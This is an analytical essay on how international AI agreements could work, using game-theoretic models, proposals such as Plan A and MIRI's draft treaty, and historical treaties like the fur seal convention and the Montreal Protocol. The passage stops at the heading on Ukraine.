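A state can benefit from making its rival safer even when the two have no agreement. Suppose that either state's system has a 0.2 chance of causing a catastrophe if that state wins. The leader then teaches the follower enough to halve the follower's figure to 0.1. If the leader still wins with a chance of 0.8, the overall chance of catastrophe falls from 0.2 to 0.18, and racing is worth

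leader: 0.8 · 0.8 · 100 − 18 = 46

follower: 0.2 · 0.9 · 100 − 18 = 0.

The leader gains 2 and the follower gains 4, although neither has promised anything. The leader benefits because it would also suffer if the follower won and then lost control of its system. But the shared lessons might also help the follower build its system faster. If the leader's chance of winning fell below about 0.77, it would be worse off than before it helped.

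Safety knowledge can also make an agreement harder to reach. If joint research halved p from 0.2 to 0.1 for both states, racing would be worth 62 to the leader and 8 to the follower. The smallest payment the leader would accept for stopping would rise from 4 to 22, and the surplus from the agreement would shrink from 40 to 10. So safety research can weaken the case for a pause while making a failed pause less dangerous. A model that treats this research only as a reward for joining would leave out that effect.

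### How the sharing agreement in "The IAEA Solution" works

In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager model a leader that can share technology with a follower in return for restraint. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. The paper is a preliminary draft, and the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, lists no journal version of it.

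The two states play over an unlimited number of periods. Each has a stock of basic AI knowledge, counted in units, and the leader starts G units ahead. At some unknown point lies transformative AI (TAI), a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation for good. Each advance by the state in front has a chance θ of reaching it. A period runs as follows:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
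2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν. With probability φ it also causes an accident, which costs both states λ.
3. The state with more knowledge decides how many units, if any, to give the other.

The leader gets α per period from each unit of knowledge that only it has. Once both states have the unit, each gets α/2. Sharing a unit therefore lowers the leader's payoff by α/2 per period and raises the follower's by the same amount. When one state reaches TAI, it gains τ in every later period and the other loses κ.

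Under the sharing agreement, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it keeps the new unit and gives the follower one older unit that it has already tested. Both stocks grow by one, so the gap stays at G. The leader makes no transfer for the final discovery, which brings TAI. If the leader misses a transfer before then, or the follower does any research, both states return permanently to whatever they would do without an agreement, which may be a race.

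Sharing deters the follower from racing because, if it raced, it would lose the free technology, have to pay for research and suffer more accidents, all for a chance at TAI that shrinks as the gap widens. The leader shares because the agreement guarantees that it will reach TAI first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader experiments, and the follower uses technology that the leader has already tried.

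### Why the gap must be neither too small nor too large

Stafford and Trager plot a case in which α is 0.9, ν is 0.4 and θ is 0.1. For each state that does research, accidents cause each side an expected loss of 0.25 per period. Winning TAI brings a payoff of 1 per period, and losing it brings a payoff of −4. A payoff in the next period counts for 95% of the same payoff now.

With these values, a period of research lowers the follower's payoff by 1.25, including the risk of an accident. It also gives the follower a 40% chance of learning something the leader already knows, which is worth 0.45 in every later period, or about 8.6 in total after discounting. The expected return is therefore about 3.4, which exceeds the 1.25 loss, so the follower would keep researching even if it had no hope of reaching TAI first.

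The leader faces a temptation whenever a transfer falls due, because keeping a unit to itself is also worth about 8.6. If the follower is far behind, the race that would result costs the leader less than that. If the follower is close, the leader risks losing TAI and has a better reason to keep sharing. In the plotted case this leaves only one gap at which both states cooperate:

| Gap in units | Follower | Leader | Outcome |
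|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Accepts the agreement | Shares | Agreement |
| 3 or more | Accepts the agreement | Prefers to stop sharing | Race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. For other parameter values, the range can include more than one gap. The agreement also depends on high stakes. If losing TAI lowers a player's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, then whatever the gap, the follower is content to let the leader win, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to share.

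When basic AI knowledge is worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up even without help. When it is worth somewhat more, the follower would race, but the leader may share with it to avoid the accidents its research would cause. Sharing can prevent a race even when the gap is very large, if the accidents would be harmful enough. When basic knowledge is worth too much compared with the accidents and other downsides of racing, the two states race whatever the gap between them.

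### Why technology can work where cash fails

Stafford and Trager also let the leader pay the follower in cash. A single large payment fails because the follower can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments are weak for a different reason. They don't add to the follower's knowledge, so the follower falls further behind with every discovery the leader makes.

If a follower would give up for good once it fell five units behind, the leader would have no reason to keep paying at that point. At a gap of four, the follower expects the payments to stop after the next discovery, so it races while it still has a chance. The leader foresees this and will not pay at four, which gives the follower a reason to race at three. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, back to the start, so the two states never reach an agreement.

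Under a sharing agreement, the follower moves forward whenever the leader does, so it remains able to race, which makes the leader keep its promise. Cash agreements unravel when discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is likely to be a long way off. When discoveries are slow, the payments can last long enough to satisfy the follower, and for some parameter values only cash works.

Stafford and Trager mention access to finished AI systems as another way to compensate the follower, but do not model it. Such access would probably have the same weakness as cash, because a follower that used the leader's systems for ten years without learning to build them would have lost most of its ability to threaten a race.

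### What happens without verification

Two extensions test the agreement when one state cannot see what the other is doing. In one, the follower can do research in secret, but it cannot make full use of its discoveries without revealing them, and an accident would expose the research. For some parameter values, the follower gains by cheating, and the leader, expecting this, never shares its technology. The follower does better by obeying when, for instance, TAI is many periods away or accidents are likely or very damaging, because it would be paying for research while already receiving the leader's technology free.

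In the other extension, the follower cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader hands over one unit on a fixed schedule. A leader that makes few discoveries can run out of units the follower does not already have. The follower cannot tell this bad luck from cheating, so the agreement always has some chance of collapsing. Stafford and Trager still find parameter values for which both states prefer to keep the agreement, mainly when TAI is likely to be far off and discoveries are neither too rare nor too frequent.

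These results weaken the common assumption that an agreement needs perfect inspection. But in each extension only one state lacks information, while two rival powers would probably both have doubts. The results also come from computing particular cases, so they show that such agreements can exist but not how often they would. Stafford and Trager say that real agreements will often need some way of detecting large-scale cheating.

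### Where the sharing agreement breaks down

The agreement removes one competitor and lets the leading one go on to build TAI. In this model, the finished TAI hurts the loser, but only accidents during development can harm everyone. A national leader who feared losing control of the finished system would see much less value in an agreement that still lets someone build it.

The follower also has no protection once TAI arrives, because neither state can make another move and the follower can no longer punish the leader. The model assumes that the follower then loses κ in every period. The follower accepts this because it expects to do even worse by racing. It would need a separate guarantee to secure a share of what the leader wins.

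Shared knowledge is also hard to measure. In the model, both states can recognise a unit of knowledge, but real research has no such unit, and one training method may matter more than a thousand minor improvements. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. A fixed date is easier to define, but the follower would still need to know whether the leader had handed over everything.

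The model also assumes that tested technology causes no accidents once the follower has it. This assumption is more plausible for a finished design than for a method that the follower can alter and use in a new setting. If the follower made its own mistakes with shared technology, the leader would gain less by sharing.

### What Plan A would share

Letting a rival keep up is central to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. In the scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote it, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI developers would publish essentially everything about how they train their systems, and other companies and countries could then catch up (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

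According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, the two countries would in return jointly control the supply of new chips and put nearly all chips in data centres that both can audit. They would also share a ceiling on AI capability, which would rise at the same rate for both. Other countries would follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of future wealth from AI.

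Publishing research would also help with verification. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay critical of the plan, quotes an episode in which a Chinese company makes progress on systems that keep learning after release. Other companies and non-profits quickly notice, American regulators object, and the two heads of government eventually agree to ban the method. A model of this needs an action that both gives away knowledge and reveals a state's own behaviour.

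If the follower in the running example catches up completely, q falls to 0.5. Racing is then worth 20 to each state, and neither has much reason to leave an agreement worth 40. But at the start, the leader would have to give up 44 for 40. Kokotajlo argues that the United States has reasons of its own to accept. He thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn against their makers under current conditions, and he fears that a president could use superintelligence to end American democracy.

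In the example, the leader would sign without payment if it believed p was above 0.222, or if the agreement were worth more. Astral Codex Ten expects safe AI to produce enough wealth to satisfy everyone. If that wealth raised the agreement's value to each state from 40 to 45, the leader would prefer the agreement to a race worth 44. A model of Plan A therefore needs to include the benefits AI would continue to produce under the agreement, because modelling it as a simple pause would omit much of the plan's expected benefit.

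If the agreement failed, the parties to Plan A would destroy data centres built after the deal, so that a new race would begin with roughly as much computing power as before the deal. They could not, however, destroy published training methods. This matters because Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A's creators see a roughly 48% chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

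As a rough illustration, suppose the agreement has a 48% chance of collapsing before either state has gained from it. If the follower has fully caught up by then, the leader can expect

0.52 · 40 + 0.48 · 20 = 30.4.

If the collapse restored the leader's old advantage, the figure would be 41.9. The difference of 11.5 is the leader's average loss from irreversible sharing.

Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot simply assume the political change that would make the policy possible. Plan A assumes, among other things, an American government willing to let China catch up. *Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China would want such a deal. The essay puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and points to China's lead in electricity, robots and much other manufacturing. In reply, one of the plan's authors conceded that China would have less reason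 to want a deal if it expected to catch up, but argued that the United States would then have more. American reluctance and Chinese lack of interest are therefore unlikely to be strongest at the same time, because the United States has less to protect if China can catch up alone.

### What other proposals would give

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an agreement that would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe AI applications. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Scher and colleagues accept that this would be costly for industry and financial markets but consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

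Access to existing AI applications makes an agreement to halt new development more valuable, but it gives a state a reason to join only if the state might lose that access by staying out. A model would therefore have to specify which applications outsiders could still use. It would also have to include the benefits members still get from current AI, because treating a halt to new development as the loss of all AI would make joining look less attractive than it is.

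Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty in 2025 that would require close oversight of AI development above a threshold of computing power. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Members would be assured that their rivals face the same audits. Safety knowledge could also spread through the network, depending on how much the institutes told each other.

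A model of this treaty needs a trigger for the pause, because states would sign before knowing whether they will have to stop. In the running example, the leading state loses 4 by giving up a race worth 44. If it thinks there is a 10% chance of a pause, its expected loss from signing is 0.4, or less if a pause comes only when racing turns out to be unusually dangerous. A national leader who doubts the danger might therefore accept a conditional pause and reject an immediate one.

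Benefit sharing covers a wider group of countries. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a GovAI report, defines it as efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. Countries could receive resources such as computing power or data, access to AI systems, or part of the financial proceeds. The report finds that supporters want to promote inclusive growth, help poorer countries make their own technological choices, or advance geopolitical aims such as partnerships on AI governance.

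The conditions attached to aid depend on its aim. Development aid would go to countries that need it, whether or not they could ever build dangerous AI. Aid given for geopolitical reasons could require recipients to accept limits or inspections. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, warn that AI's current path risks excluding billions of people from its benefits. A fund for these people might do a great deal of good without changing the behaviour of the two states most likely to race.

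A model could show whether benefit sharing supports an agreement only if it included countries that cannot win a race themselves but can help or obstruct those that can. These countries might host data centres, make equipment for chip factories or refuse inspections. Astral Codex Ten describes sharing with other countries as a nice but not strictly necessary gesture. But Plan A would eventually include every country that controls part of the chip supply chain, so at least some of them could bargain over their participation.

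### The objection that aid spreads dangerous capability

Aid that helps a follower stay in an agreement can also help it build what the agreement forbids. Stafford and Trager cite studies finding that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. One of these studies also found that joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme, so the effect of aid may depend on the conditions attached to it.

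In the running example, even a little spread would cancel the benefit of the aid. Suppose the aid lowers q to 0.7 but creates a chance r of catastrophe even while both states remain in the agreement. The agreement is then worth 40 − 140r to each state, while racing is still worth 36 to the leader. If r exceeds about 2.9%, the leader does better by leaving the agreement, despite the aid.

One way to limit the danger is to share only older technology, as in Stafford and Trager's model. The leader has already tested what it shares, and the follower stops experimenting. Without the aid, the follower might make the same discoveries alone and cause more accidents in the process. This argument is good when the follower is capable of racing, but it is a weaker justification for giving advanced technology to a country that had no programme and no prospect of starting one.

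Another approach relies on controlling chips. Powerful methods matter less if they need huge data centres, because inspectors can find those. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing. Another warned that open research could produce an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. A third feared that people would use newly published techniques to improve models they had already downloaded. Much of the disagreement over Plan A's openness is about which of these commenters is right.

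The commenter who worried about efficient algorithms proposed restricting advanced research to people with security clearances and placing Chinese and American researchers in each other's laboratories. That would keep methods from the public, but both governments would learn them and, as another commenter replied, could each secretly run a dangerous system that needed few chips. One of the plan's authors added that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Even the commenter who wanted secrecy granted that withholding knowledge from foreign powers encourages them to invest more in their own research.

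A leader could also give access without giving away methods. Plan A applies part of this idea to public releases, where the AI systems are supposed to be bad at AI research. Hosting computing power gives similar control, because the host can monitor how the recipient uses it and switch it off. But a follower that depends on the leader's goodwill cannot easily resume a race if the leader breaks its word. The safest forms of aid therefore do the least to preserve the follower's threat to resume racing, and in Stafford and Trager's model that threat keeps the leader sharing.

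## Rewards for compliance compared with penalties

An agreement can discourage cheating by threatening members with a penalty or by paying them for as long as they obey. In the running example, the leader gets 40 by obeying and 52 by racing in secret, so it gains 12 by cheating. To deter the leader, the agreement must make the expected loss from cheating at least as large as that gain.

### The compliance condition

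Let g be the gain from cheating, d the chance that inspectors detect it, P the penalty, and w the payments that a detected cheat forfeits. Suppose for now that a cheat keeps its gain even if inspectors catch it. If the agreement is worth V to a member before any payments, the member can expect

obeying: V + w

cheating: V + g + (1 − d) · w − d · P.

Obeying is at least as good as cheating when

g ≤ d · (P + w).

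With g = 12 and d = 0.4, P + w must be at least 12/0.4 = 30. The leader must stand to lose 2.5 times what it could gain, because it would probably escape detection. If d were 0.8, P + w would only need to be 15.

Only payments that are still due count towards w, so a single payment on signing adds nothing to it.

A cheater may also lose its gain if its rival finds out and starts racing too. In the example, the leader would then fall from 52 back to 36, a loss of 16. Penalties and forfeited payments would need to supply only the other 14.

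*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) relies entirely on this kind of response. In its illustrative example, two states get 2.5 each if both pause. A state that advances in secret gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time, but only 1 if the rival does. Successful cheating therefore gains 0.7, while a timely response lowers the cheater's payoff by 2.2, so a detection chance of about 32% is enough to deter cheating. At this threshold a cheat would still succeed about 68% of the time, which may be too often for a government that fears catastrophe.

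### Why penalties and payments affect joining differently

Now suppose the leader's chance of winning a race is 0.8, so it needs at least 44 to join. Cheating still gains it 12, and d is still 0.4. Three schemes put 30 at stake:

| Scheme | Leader obeys | Leader cheats, on average | Follower, if the leader obeys | Does the leader join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 | No |
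| Payment of 30 | 70 | 70 | 10 | Yes |
| Payment of 4 and penalty of 26 | 44 | 44 | 36 | Yes |

All three deter cheating equally well, because deterrence depends on the sum of P and w. The leader's decision to join depends only on w, as long as inspectors never accuse an honest state. The penalty alone therefore gives the leader no reason to sign, while the payment of 30 is far more than the follower needs to spend. The follower does best by paying the 4 that brings the leader in and relying on a penalty for the rest of the deterrence.

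### False accusations

Inspectors can make mistakes. Let f be the chance that they find an obeying state guilty. That state then loses f · (P + w) on average, and the compliance condition becomes

g ≤ (d − f) · (P + w).

If f, the chance that an honest member is penalized by mistake, is 0.1, the stake needed rises from 30 to 40, and an honest member loses 4 on average. The leader that would have joined for a payment of 4 now needs a payment of 8, combined with a penalty of 32. A leader whose outside option is worth 36 would have joined without payment, but the risk of a mistaken penalty of 40 now cancels its gain from joining.

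Stricter inspection doesn't necessarily help. Suppose inspectors accept weaker evidence of cheating, which raises d to 0.6 and f to 0.3. The difference is still 0.3, so the agreement still needs a stake of 40, but an honest member now loses 12 on average instead of 4. If f were as high as d, no penalty or payment would deter cheating, because obeying would not reduce the chance of punishment.

Forfeitable payments also give the payer a reason to make false accusations, since a guilty finding saves it money. An independent body could reduce this problem by deciding each case. Gan's model leaves out both mistakes and lies because it assumes that every finding is true.

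### An evolutionary model of rewards and punishments

The compliance condition assumes that someone will provide the rewards and punishments. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies whether competitors would do so themselves. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy others who are doing well rather than calculate the best move. Its model of the race comes from *To regulate or not* (2019).

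Developers from a population of 100 meet in pairs and race for about 100 rounds. A safe developer pays a small cost each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves at speed s, for example 1.5. The first to finish wins a large prize, but an unsafe winner has a chance r of a setback that destroys everything it has gained.

A strategy spreads by imitation. A player with payoff A copies another with payoff B with probability

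1 / (1 + e^(−β(B − A))),

where β measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random. Han and colleagues then calculate how much of the time the population spends with each strategy.

When two safe developers race, each expects half the prize. Two unsafe developers also expect half each, but they finish s times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − r. Safety is therefore better for the pair when r exceeds 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one, so safety tends to spread only when r exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, this gives three ranges:

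| Chance of a setback, r | Better for the pair | Strategy that spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe |

Intervention is needed only in the middle range. Han and colleagues add safe developers that punish or reward their rivals. A punisher slows a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for instance by refusing to collaborate with it. A rewarder speeds up a rival that was safe, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. Both slow themselves down somewhat by doing this.

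### When punishment goes too far and when reward does better

Suppose punishing slows the punisher by 0.3 and the target by 1. The punisher then moves at 0.7 and the unsafe developer at 0.5, so the punisher wins. This makes safety more common in the middle range. But punishers also win when r is below 0.33, even though unsafe development would have been better for both. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

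Punishment can work even when it hurts the punisher as much as the target. If each loses at least 1.5 in speed, neither can finish, and the unsafe developer never gets the prize. Punishers still do well when they meet each other, so their strategy can spread throughout the middle range.

Rewards work only when they speed up the recipient more than they slow the giver. If a reward slows the giver by 1.5 and speeds up the recipient by 3, two teams that reward each other each move at a speed of 1 + 3 − 1.5 = 2.5. Rewarding then has the advantage over unsafe development when r exceeds about 0.44. Without rewards, safe development has that advantage only when r exceeds about 0.78. With these values and r = 0.75, Han and colleagues find less unsafe behaviour with rewards than with punishments. When incentives slow their user less or are less effective, punishment usually does at least as well in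 the middle range.

Rewarders remain rare because a safe developer that accepts rewards without giving any is faster than the developer that rewards it, so others copy the non-rewarder. Unsafe developers then spread again, and rewarders can displace them. When r is low, this cycle lets unsafe development return, so rewards do not cause over-regulation. When both punishers and rewarders are present, the results resemble those with punishers alone.

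Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and that punishments are stronger when the risk is known to be high. This advice depends on their assumption that a setback hurts only the developer that took the risk. If an accident could harm everyone, unsafe development might be bad for society even when r is low, and what the model counts as over-regulation might be worthwhile.

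Speed is also a poor proxy for the rewards in a treaty meant to slow AI down, because a reward in the model makes development faster, whereas a cash payment for pausing need not. The model also assumes that players can see whether their rival was safe in the previous round and that unsafe players never retaliate against those who punish them, but two governments could not rely on either assumption.

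### Later work by the same researchers

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers first choose whether to promise safety. Only those that break their promise can be punished. When risk is low, developers openly refuse to promise and continue unsafely, which avoids over-regulation. In much of the middle range of risk, the most successful strategy is to promise, keep the promise and punish those that break theirs. Developers using this strategy also race unsafely against anyone who refuses to promise, so refusing brings no advantage.

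Similar results hold when an outside institution does the punishing. But if punishment is inefficient, developers that promise and cheat can survive. Developers that refuse to promise also remain free to race under this scheme, which would be dangerous if their accidents harmed everyone.

*Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han 2021) directly addresses the difference between joining an agreement and complying with it. Pairs of players decide whether to sign an agreement before playing a prisoner's dilemma. If both sign, they split the cost of joining. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. An institution can either add a fixed amount to the payoffs of members who comply or subtract the same amount from the payoffs of members who defect.

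With a reward or punishment of 2, joining and complying can spread against the other strategies if the pair's joining cost is below 6 with rewards or below 2 with punishments. Cooperation gains each player 1, and punishments don't apply to players who never sign, so neither player would join an agreement that only punishes if its own joining cost were above 1. A reward of 2 raises that limit to 3.

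Han also finds that spending part of the budget on encouraging players to join often increases cooperation, especially when the rest funds punishments. If too much goes to encouraging them to join, players sign and then cheat. Punishment does better than reward only when both the budget and the cost of joining are low. These comparisons assume that a unit of money buys as much reward as punishment, which may not be true for states.

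*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested the race itself, without rewards or punishments, using the choices of 338 people playing in pairs. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose unsafe development. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and falling behind also tended to encourage it. These last two findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned, so they need confirmation.

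The results from the human races still raise doubts about the 2020 model, in which adding players who copy their opponent's last move made no difference. They do not directly contradict that finding, because the human races averaged nine rounds instead of 100. But if people respond to each other in this way, a punishment could provoke retaliation that the model leaves out.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race. Some models could recall the rules but struggled to keep track of the race or calculate expected payoffs. The models' choices are therefore weak evidence of how governments would respond to incentives.

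### Whether chips for members are a reward or a penalty

Rewards and penalties can be hard to tell apart. If an agreement allows only members to buy advanced chips, the rule could be a reward or a penalty, depending on whether a state could buy them before the agreement.

Let access to chips be worth 10, and let the agreement's other rules cost a member 6. One state has no chips before the agreement, while another can buy them freely:

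| Before the agreement | No agreement exists | Others agree, but the state stays out | The state joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to chips | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Free access to chips | 10 | 0 | 4 |

Once the agreement exists, either state gains 4 by joining. But compared with having no agreement, the state that had no chips gains 4, so the chips are a reward, while the state that already had them loses 6, so the threat of losing them is a penalty. The second state may still sign, but it has good reason to oppose the agreement beforehand or develop its own chips.

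A model that compares joining only with staying out would omit this difference and overstate the surplus, because it would assign both states a gain of 4.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), suggests attracting members with security and access to AI infrastructure, and using economic sanctions where stronger incentives are needed. According to one co-author, other countries could join and get chips to run existing AI models, or stay out and either go without chips or risk having members disrupt their AI activities. The co-author expects few countries to find staying out attractive, but assumes that at least some world leaders are already very worried about superintelligence.

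Offering access to advanced chips rewards a country that never had them, but mainly lets a country that already buys them avoid a loss. In either case, disrupting the country's AI programme is a penalty if other states would have left it alone without the agreement.

Existing export controls make the baseline harder to choose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would restrict chip sales to countries outside it, building on the American controls introduced in October 2022. If China could buy restricted chips by signing, that access would be a reward relative to the controls, but relative to the years before them it would only end a penalty. The American decision in 2025 to allow some chip sales in return for a share of the revenue changed the baseline again. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats such controls as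 an existing form of conditional access that safety rules could extend.

### Who funds rewards and who carries out punishments

A reward has to be paid every time a member complies, but a penalty that deters cheating may never have to be used. In the running example, the follower pays 30 if the leader obeys, whereas a penalty of 30 costs nothing if nobody cheats and inspectors make no mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds a similar trade-off for companies, in which subsidies increase both safety investment and profits but need public money, while fines need no extra funds but reduce profits.

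States can free-ride when others fund rewards, just as they can when others show restraint. If ten states each gained 5 from the leader's restraint, they could pay it 30 by contributing 3 each, but each would rather let the other nine pay. Rewarders in the 2020 model have the same problem with safe developers that accept help but give none. Kapelko's proposed broker needs no donors because it charges a fee on each deal.

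Punishment has a similar problem because it may lower the punisher's payoff while others avoid that loss. The 2021 model of voluntary promises by Han and colleagues includes second-order free-riders, their term for safe developers that leave punishment to others but are still protected by it.

If an agreement required chip exporters to stop selling to a violator, each would have to give up sales, and the penalty would weaken if any of them resumed selling. Current chip export controls already rely on cooperation from countries such as Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that shared export controls are hard to protect against a country that later decides to break the agreement.

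A threat to resume racing can also fail because carrying it out would be too dangerous. In Gan's example, a state that discovers cheating gets a payoff of 1 if it resumes racing and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so the threat is credible. These payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe when both states race and 20% when only one does. If the chance of catastrophe when both race rose above about 53%, the state would do better to wait, and its rival would have no reason to believe the threat. National leaders who greatly fear a race may therefore be more willing to sign an agreement but less able to enforce it by threatening to race.

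*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into preventing states from acquiring uncontrolled resources, detecting any they have, and stopping controlled resources from escaping. Even with reliable inspections, a treaty would also need to name who responds to a violation. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge, so if one cheated, much of the burden of punishing it would fall on the other.

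States could instead deposit money with a third party before the agreement starts and get it back only if they comply. This would remove the need for donors, and other states would not have to collect a fine from an unwilling government. But a deposit affects a state's decision to join in the same way a penalty does, because getting its own money back leaves it no richer. A leader that needs 44 to join would still refuse an agreement worth 40, so someone else would have to provide the remaining 4.

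## What compensation and aid did in past treaties

Governments have paid each other to give up seal hunting, industrial chemicals and nuclear weapons. These deals faced late deliveries, suspicious parliaments and payments that nobody could take back. Most models of AI agreements leave out these problems.

| Agreement | Who paid | Payment | What the recipients owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Pacific fur seals, 1911 | United States, Russia and Japan | Shares of the skins taken on land, plus American cash advances | No seal hunting at sea |
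| Montreal Protocol's fund, 1991 | Mainly developed countries | The extra cost of replacing banned chemicals | A gradual end to their use |
| Ukraine, 1994 | Russia and the United States | Reactor fuel, debt relief, money for dismantling and security assurances | All nuclear warheads on its territory |
| North Korea, 1994 | South Korea, Japan, the United States and others | Two reactors, and fuel oil until the first was ready | A freeze on its nuclear programme, then its dismantling |

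### Fur seals: a share of the catch

Northern fur seals bred on a few islands belonging to the United States, Russia and Japan, but spent much of the year at sea, where Canadian and Japanese crews hunted them from ships. The *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*, which Great Britain signed on Canada's behalf in 1911, banned this hunting in the North Pacific north of the thirtieth parallel. In return, the countries with breeding islands shared the skins they took on land.

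The United States and Russia each owed Canada 15% of their skins every year, and Japan another 15%. If the Americans took 10,000 skins, Canada and Japan would get 1,500 each. Japan, which had its own herd, owed 10% each to the United States, Canada and Russia. The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each when the treaty took effect, and recovered this advance by keeping some of the skins it owed.

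The ban helped cover its own cost, because seals that survived at sea could add to the harvest on land. The recipients also earned more as the herds grew, which gave them a reason to obey the ban.

But a country with breeding islands could reduce what it owed by killing fewer seals, though the treaty limited this. The United States had to deliver at least 1,000 skins a year each to Canada and Japan, even if that came to more than 15%. If it banned killing for a year, it owed each of them $10,000, which it could later recover in skins with 4% interest. It could stop paying if an official count found fewer than 100,000 seals. Russia and Japan could halt their harvests freely only in the first five years. After that, they had to kill at least 5% of their seals each year, with exceptions for depleted herds.

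The recipients' agents collected the skins on the islands at the end of each season. The three countries with herds ran patrols at sea. Any member could seize a ship it caught hunting, but only the ship's own country could try the crew. Members also agreed not to import sealskins that lacked an official mark.

The treaty lasted until Japan withdrew in 1941, and the American herd grew several-fold while it was in force. Part of that growth may have come because the United States halted commercial killing on land between 1912 and 1917. The four countries, with the Soviet Union in Russia's place, later signed an *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals*.

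The United States, Japan and Russia negotiated a *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter* in 1897, but it failed when Britain disapproved. This suggests that the 1911 treaty might also have failed without Britain. The offer of skins and cash may explain why Britain agreed in 1911. Another explanation is that the herds had shrunk so much by then that the sealing fleets had little left to lose.

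The import ban is a third explanation, since it closed the main markets to illegal skins. But the ban depended on Britain's participation, because London was the centre of the trade, so the payments probably helped make this penalty possible.

### The Montreal Protocol: paying the extra cost

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including some once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members set up the Multilateral Fund in 1991 to help developing countries meet their obligations. The fund pays for industrial projects, technical advice and training.

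According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), the fund covers incremental costs, the extra expense of complying with the protocol. If a refrigerator factory would have spent $7 million on new equipment anyway, and equipment that avoids the banned chemicals costs $10 million, the incremental cost is $3 million. The fund therefore pays compensation but no share of the surplus.

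Recipients have reason to exaggerate their costs and donors have reason to understate them, so an expert panel estimates the total need before governments negotiate each three-year budget. For 2027–2029 the estimates ran from $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion, according to a draft meeting report by the UN Environment Programme. In 2023 the parties agreed on $1 billion, the largest budget until then, according to Refindustry's *MOP 35 decides to replenish of the Multilateral Fund*. The short budget cycle lets donors adjust to new information, but it leaves recipients unsure of funding beyond the next three years.

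Countries report how much of each chemical they use, and a committee of members examines possible violations and recommends ways to correct them. Funding does not guarantee success. Hydrofluorocarbons replaced many of the original chemicals but warm the climate. EIA (2025), a campaign group, found that 14 of the 122 countries with usable data reported consuming more of them than their baselines, and eight of the 14 already had approved plans for reducing consumption. Some of the figures date from 2023, a year before the first limits on developing countries took effect, so not every excess was a violation.

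The money probably brought some important members into the Montreal Protocol. China and India stayed out of the original agreement and joined only after its members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries comply. But the protocol also bars members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, which made staying out more costly as membership grew, and chemical companies were developing substitutes, which made joining cheaper.

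These explanations are hard to separate because each factor affects the same decision, whether to join. If joining costs a country 6 and the trade ban would cost it 4 as an outsider, a payment of 2 is enough to bring it in. Without the ban, the payment would have to be 6. The trade ban probably mattered most to small countries that imported the chemicals, and the fund to large ones that could make their own. A model that includes only the payment would attribute some of the trade ban's effect to the payment.

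### Ukraine: fuel for warheads

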